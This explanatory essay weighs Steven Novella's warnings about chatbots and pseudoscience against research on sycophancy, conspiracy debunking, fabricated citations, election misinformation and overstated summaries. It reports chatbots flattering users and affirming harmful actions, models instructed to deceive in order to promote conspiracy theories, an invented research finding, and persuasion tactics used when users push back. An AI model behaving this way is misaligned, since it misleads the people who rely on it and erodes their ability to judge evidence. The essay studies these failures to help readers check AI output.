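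On average, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans." This figure appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* takes it to mean that a model is 49% more likely than a person to agree. On ordinary advice, the models were 48 points above the human rate of 39%. They endorsed 51% of the Reddit posters, whom the forum never endorsed, and 47% of the harmful actions. Those three numbers average about 49, and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posters because the human rate was zero. If the figure is in percentage points, the models approved of what users did in about 87% of requests for ordinary advice.

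Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply swayed them just as much.

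These results support Novella on flattery and help explain the oracle problem. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair," and people who saw an adviser as objective were more strongly affected by its flattery. But the experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them surer. The models are also from an earlier generation, and the study covers personal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. It doesn't show that a chatbot will agree that homeopathy works. The study of nonsensical drug requests is closer to that question, and in that study a simple reminder to check the facts made models much less compliant.

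### Chatbots that argue back

The strongest evidence against Novella's pessimism comes from a study of people with beliefs much like those he has spent his career opposing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would end at about 64, still leaning toward the theory but less sure of it.

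A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Popular conspiracy theories concern heavily documented subjects, so a model has far more material to learn from than it has for a stranger's birthday.

Science later attached an expression of concern to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analysis, and the reduction was still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced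 the results in two independent experiments.

Later work extends the finding. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, the effect persisted through most changes to how the conversation worked. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found the effect with beliefs that have lasted for centuries. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are just emerging.

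Whether a chatbot flatters someone or talks them out of a false belief depends largely on its instructions. In the 2024 experiments, researchers told the model to argue against the participant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it, with permission to lie. The models substantially raised belief when told to promote the theory and lowered it when told to debunk it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

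Unlike those participants, Ullman could write his own prompts and stop whenever he liked. People who most need a skeptical chatbot may be the least likely to ask for one, and both Costello's and Cheng's results suggest they would prefer one that isn't skeptical. That supports Novella's view that the outcome depends heavily on the user. It does not establish his broader claim that AI is "increasingly the medium through which pseudoscience is being spread," because none of these studies measured whether ordinary use creates more false beliefs than it corrects.

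Developers can also limit the harm. When Costello and colleagues told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction could reverse the damage. The debunking conversations also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward, while the promoting conversations had little effect on the posts.

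### Fake references in published papers

Science communicators rely on being able to trace a claim to a published paper, but AI tools sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, found this out when a journal questioned a reference in his own manuscript. An AI tool he had used to polish the text had inserted a nonexistent source. He and his colleagues then searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, containing 97 million citations, and published the results in The Lancet. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*).

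That is only about one citation in 24,000, but the problem is growing quickly:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. Most of these papers had only one or two fake references among several dozen real ones, which suggests carelessness more often than fraud. When Topaz did his audit, publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

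Not every nonexistent reference is AI's fault. People made up or garbled citations before chatbots existed, and the reference alone doesn't show who or what invented it. If people caused all the cases in 2023 and continued at the same rate, they would account for about a tenth of those in early 2026. But people were already using ChatGPT in 2023, and other sources of bad papers may have grown since. Topaz says the rise went "vertical" in 2024, after AI tools became common, and considers a strong link to AI very reasonable. Individual cases are harder to judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an anonymous complaint accusing a professor of responsible AI of including hallucinated references in a book. The professor denied fabricating any and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes," and the misconduct case did not go forward.

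Topaz worries most that a fictional study could eventually influence treatment, because reviews combine the results of trials, guidelines cite the reviews, and doctors follow the guidelines. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2025) also mentions a Canadian government report on using AI ethically in education that cited several sources that don't exist.

Chatbots can also direct people to real papers that journals have retracted. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a study by Brian Wansink as the most relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. In an earlier, larger test, which the University of Sheffield describes in *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, researchers had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or otherwise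 questionable papers 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other problems. This fits Novella's remark that chatbots reflect the weight of information online, since a widely discussed paper can get far more attention there than its retraction.

### AI slop and self-government

Novella makes his most political argument about AI in *What To Do About AI Slop* (NeuroLogica Blog, July 2025), which he wrote a day after giving a seminar on critical thinking to high school students who wanted to know how to tell AI content from the real thing. He warned that any advice he gave would soon be out of date, because extra fingers and garbled lettering were already disappearing from AI images, and AI text, which he had seen described as "blandly competent," was improving too. He concluded that people should assume they won't be able to tell the difference. A photograph or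 video would then prove nothing until someone had verified it independently, and anyone could dismiss a real one as fake, "at least for a news cycle."

He still wants individuals to trace claims to their sources and look for contrary evidence. But he compares relying on this alone to fighting crime by telling people to lock their doors. Societies also need police, social programs and street lighting. For AI content, he supports or considers reasonable:

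- a requirement that AI companies put watermarks or metadata in what their systems generate, in a form users can easily check
- bans on some content, such as child sexual abuse material, which companies could enforce by blocking prompts
- legal rights over one's own image, to prevent deepfakes made without consent
- a requirement that platforms filter out or label deepfakes

He would also like platforms to filter AI-generated misinformation, but he admits there is "no easy answer to who determines what is misinformation." Technology companies were eager to give up that job. He doesn't say who should do it instead, only that society should look again for a workable compromise. This is a serious gap, because a body with the power to remove falsehoods could also remove true claims that it finds inconvenient. Watermarks and image rights avoid most of this problem because they depend on where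 content came from and whose likeness it uses, not on whether it is true.

Companies have begun to adopt the first measure. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes an invisible watermark that can survive screenshots, metadata that travels with an image, and a preview of a public tool that checks for both. The tool only identifies images from OpenAI's own products, and the company acknowledges that such methods are not a complete solution. They also largely do not cover plain text, which makes up much of the slop that Novella worries about.

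Novella's underlying concern is democracy. He argues that self-government requires reliable information, and that citizens may give up looking for it if misinformation exceeds it by orders of magnitude. They would then believe whatever feels good, which would make them easy to control and their votes meaningless. He presents this as an open question. The effects of so much misinformation on voters are hard to measure, but it is much easier to test whether chatbots can answer basic questions about voting.

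### What chatbots tell voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The test used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests to people searching about candidates and voting. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% of them could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

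Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude was wrong or outdated on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Across all the questions, including those about candidates, Gardner reports that 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and that Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

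Other tests in 2026 gave different numbers, partly because they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of answers as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. About 12% could have seriously misled a voter. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher error rate of nearly 36% from a study that asked four chatbots about election news and other current affairs. The States United Democracy Center was more positive, finding answers technically accurate but often incomplete or poorly sourced.

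Voting rules are hard for chatbots to get right because they differ from state to state and change between elections. A model can easily repeat an old deadline from its training data or an outdated web page. None of these tests followed voters, so they don't show how many people acted on a wrong answer or whether those people would have done better with an ordinary search.

The Washington Post's test connects these errors to Novella's fears about slop. Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots make more than 3,000 voter guides, using addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often cited inaccurate websites that had apparently been written with AI. Schaul and Duncan note that OpenAI and Anthropic made serious errors despite having arranged for trusted organizations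 to supply election information. Novella wants AI content labeled so that people can recognize it. Chatbots that search the web could also use the labels.

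## How does Novella say people should use chatbots for research?

Novella has offered advice on using chatbots since early 2023, when he wrote on Science-Based Medicine that writers could use ChatGPT in their research but couldn't "rely on it to be accurate, thorough, or stylish." He says the results vary wildly with the user's habits, though he adds that he is not telling anyone to use AI.

He accepts chatbots for finding ideas, filling gaps in knowledge and starting a search. He objects to people treating an answer as authoritative, offering it as evidence in an argument, as Ullman did, or letting the model do their thinking. His practical advice is spread over several posts. In the order someone would use it, it comes to seven steps, of which the second and seventh are inferences from what he wrote:

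1. Consider whether the question suits a chatbot. In *AI and Pseudoscience*, which Science-Based Medicine had published by 2026, Novella is more comfortable with simple facts than with controversies.
2. Ask a neutral question (inferred). This follows from Novella's 2023 remark that phrasing tends to bias the answer.
3. Tell the chatbot to be skeptical, not to flatter, to be harshly critical, and to make the strongest case for the other side. This also comes from *AI and Pseudoscience*.
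4. Repeat those instructions as the conversation goes on, as Novella said he has to do in *LLMs Will Lie to be Helpful* on NeuroLogica Blog in October 2025.
5. Trace any important claim to its original source and read it. Novella described doing this himself in early 2023 and recommended it in *What To Do About AI Slop* on NeuroLogica Blog in July 2025.
6. Use several sources and look for evidence against the claim, especially if you want it to be true. This is from the same July 2025 post, where Novella was giving students rules for all information, not just chatbot answers.
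7. Cite the source and not the chatbot (inferred). This follows from his objection to chatbot output as evidence in *AI and Pseudoscience*.

### Do skeptical prompts work?

Novella doesn't explain why each prompt should help, but his account of chatbots suggests some reasons. An instruction changes which words are likely to come next. Telling the model not to flatter works against the praise that RLHF favors, and asking for skepticism makes it more likely to discuss weak evidence. Asking for harsh criticism rules out an answer that is mostly compliments. Asking for the other side's strongest case may be the most useful of the four, because it can turn up studies and arguments the user didn't know to look for.

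None of these prompts gives the model facts it lacks, though. A model told to be harsh will produce objections even to a good idea, so its criticism is no better evidence than praise. The criticism is useful for raising points that the user can check.

Tests of similar instructions have had mixed results. In the study of nonsensical drug requests, models complied much less often when reminded to recall the medical facts first. But *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that asking for accuracy can have the opposite effect. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions broader than the originals. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes,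 but Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek overgeneralized in 29% of its summaries when given a plain request and 67% when asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o's rate rose from 48% to 61%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. The measure is strict, since changing "was" to "is" can count as overgeneralizing. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

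*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) cites more encouraging research on six models and 100 peer-reviewed articles, in which extra instructions made the models less likely to claim causes that the articles had not shown. Perhaps an instruction such as "recall the facts first" helps because, unlike "don't be inaccurate," it gives the model something specific to do. None of these experiments tested Novella's own prompts. His prompts take seconds to type and are worth trying, but asking for skepticism doesn't guarantee a sound answer.

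The effect may not last, either. Novella reports that he can fix problems in ChatGPT's answers by telling it to address them, but that the models "forget" such prompts over time and return to their "core programming." He bases this on his own experience and gives no examples or counts. One likely reason is that an instruction is only a few words, and its influence can fade as the conversation adds thousands more. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes a related effect in Grok-4, which changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after exposure to 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, although nobody had used a prompt designed to sway it. Novella's models returned to their defaults rather than moving to a new position, so the causes may differ. Illingworth suggests putting standing requests in a chatbot's custom instructions, which saves retyping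 them but may not stop the model from reverting.

### An invented finding in a real paper

In April 2026, Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, asked Claude to summarize a research paper. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth knew this was wrong because he had written the paper, *Rhyme and reason*, with Kirsten Jack. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and the other for asylum seekers and refugees. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and Illingworth and Jack analyzed the poems to see what the participants knew and thought about it. They did not study memory, and the paper does not contain the 27% figure. The summary also dated the paper 2019 instead of 2018.

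Suppose someone who has never read the paper wants to use that figure and follows Novella's steps. The question doesn't look controversial, so the first step gives no warning. A skeptical prompt might raise doubts about the sample size of an experiment that never took place. Confirming that the reference exists doesn't help, because the title, authors and journal are all real, and the year is off by only one, which looks like a slip. Checking other sources could even make matters worse by turning up a genuine study in which poetry helped memory a little.

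Anyone who opened the paper and searched for "27", or read how the researchers ran the workshops, would see that the finding wasn't there. Illingworth makes this check easier with a prompt that asks the chatbot to give a source for every factual statement, including the title, author, year and link, and to quote the exact sentence that supports the statement. He warns that a chatbot can also invent the source and the sentence, so users still have to open the source and check for the sentence themselves.

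Illingworth spotted the error in this example because he already knew the answer. People who use chatbots to fill gaps in their knowledge are less able to notice errors, so they depend more on the later steps.

### When the source supports only part of the claim

Illingworth says that chatbots have almost stopped giving him fake references. He now sees summaries that overstate their sources, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures this problem in systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if the evidence supports part of it but does not justify its full strength or breadth.

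Their method uses LLMs to extract a report's main conclusions and collect evidence for and against each one from the documents the report cites. An LLM then scores each conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, and the researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5, which include pure fabrication, stayed below 2% for all of these systems. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because LLMs did the scoring, but the systems overstated conclusions far more often than they invented them.

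Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it overstated less than most of the other systems. Failing to read sources therefore can't fully explain overstatement, although Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can help.

These errors are harder to catch than the 27% because a user who opens a cited paper may find exactly what the chatbot reported. In one example, a report favored a newer way of generating images over the method behind Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. A cited paper did say that its model had beaten a version of Stable Diffusion in human evaluations, but a table in the same paper showed the new model scoring lower on another test. Tracing the claim to its source would not reveal this problem unless the user also looked for evidence against the claim, as Novella's sixth step requires.

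### Research tools that search first

Some tools for academics search the literature before a model writes anything, which should prevent fake references. One of them, Consensus, guarantees on its website that every paper it cites is real. In *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, published by the McGill Office for Science and Society, Jonathan Jarry describes trying to make Consensus fail in 2025. He found no invented references. When he asked about an eye disease he had made up, Consensus reported finding no relevant papers.

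Consensus was less reliable at handling real papers. It displays a colored bar showing how many papers answer yes or no to a question. For whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the bar leaned heavily toward yes, but Consensus also wrote that there was not enough evidence in humans. The bar apparently counts weak and strong studies equally.

The wording of a question also affected the answer, which supports the advice to ask neutral questions. Jarry got a favorable answer when he asked about the "benefits" of cupping, and a much more sober one that drew on different papers when he asked for the "scientific consensus." Even identical questions produced different answers. He asked three times how safe acetaminophen is during pregnancy, and only one answer mentioned that the mother's illness or fever, rather than the drug, might explain the apparent risk to the fetus. Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian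 at the Université de Montréal, got opposite answers from two of the tool's modes about which kind of surgical flap causes more complications, but the contradiction had disappeared when Jarry repeated the question.

Consensus also gave Jarry answers that favored pseudoscience, including that ear acupuncture had "some health benefits." Jarry points out that much of the criticism of such treatments appears on blogs and podcasts and in magazines, which a tool limited to academic papers doesn't search. Novella worries about chatbots repeating the predominant view on the internet, but on a fringe treatment the predominant view in journals can be more misleading. His advice to seek different perspectives therefore applies even to someone who reads only scientific papers.

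Jarry's tests were informal, and Consensus may have improved since. Bergeron's advice to use these tools to find papers, and then read the papers, applies either way. Novella similarly starts with Google and works back to primary sources.

### The cost of checking

Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. An answer with 15 factual claims would therefore take half an hour to check quickly and two and a half hours to check well. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, notes that checking can take up the time AI was supposed to save. Illingworth checks only numbers and statements he intends to repeat, and Novella asks people to investigate for themselves when something is important. If only three of the 15 claims matter, checking them quickly takes six minutes.

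Axios describes a Harvard study that suggests asking the chatbot whether it is sure is an unreliable check, though a faster one. When consultants challenged answers they thought were wrong, the model's responses contained flattery and other persuasion techniques, and more of them as the consultants pushed back harder.

Many people don't check even when the stakes are high. Axios mentions a reporter covering AI who lost a job for publishing quotes that an AI had invented, and a book about AI and truth that contained made-up or misattributed quotes. It also cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers neglected to validate AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. How often people skip checks is harder to establish, because the fake references in published papers reveal only the cases that reviewers and editors also missed.

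Trust seems to be part of the reason. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. According to Sosnovskikh's summary, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. This is a correlation, and people may trust AI more with easy tasks. Refractor describes an experiment closer to Novella's worry about letting a model do one's thinking. Ninety-one students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen, half with an older version of ChatGPT and half with Google, which had not yet added AI answers. They then wrote an explanation without notes. The ChatGPT users found the task very easy but gave "surprisingly bad answers," according to one of the researchers.

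### Do better models make checking unnecessary?

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, starting from questions that at least one of five recent models had gotten wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

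This is not a test of factual research. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and one question asked how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam. The models also answered in a single turn, without searching. Because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble, the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

For research, it still matters whether a model is usually right or always right. If a model gets 97% of individual facts right and its errors are independent, a list of 30 facts will be free of mistakes only about 40% of the time, and nothing in a flawed list will show which facts are wrong. Asking the same question again in a fresh conversation is an easy partial test. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Agreement is weaker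 evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Better models make it reasonable to check less when little depends on the answer. But Illingworth and Axios both warn that people who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and a user who used to check everything and catch nearly every error now checks nothing. Even though the model makes fewer errors, 5% of the claims the user accepts are now false, up from almost none.
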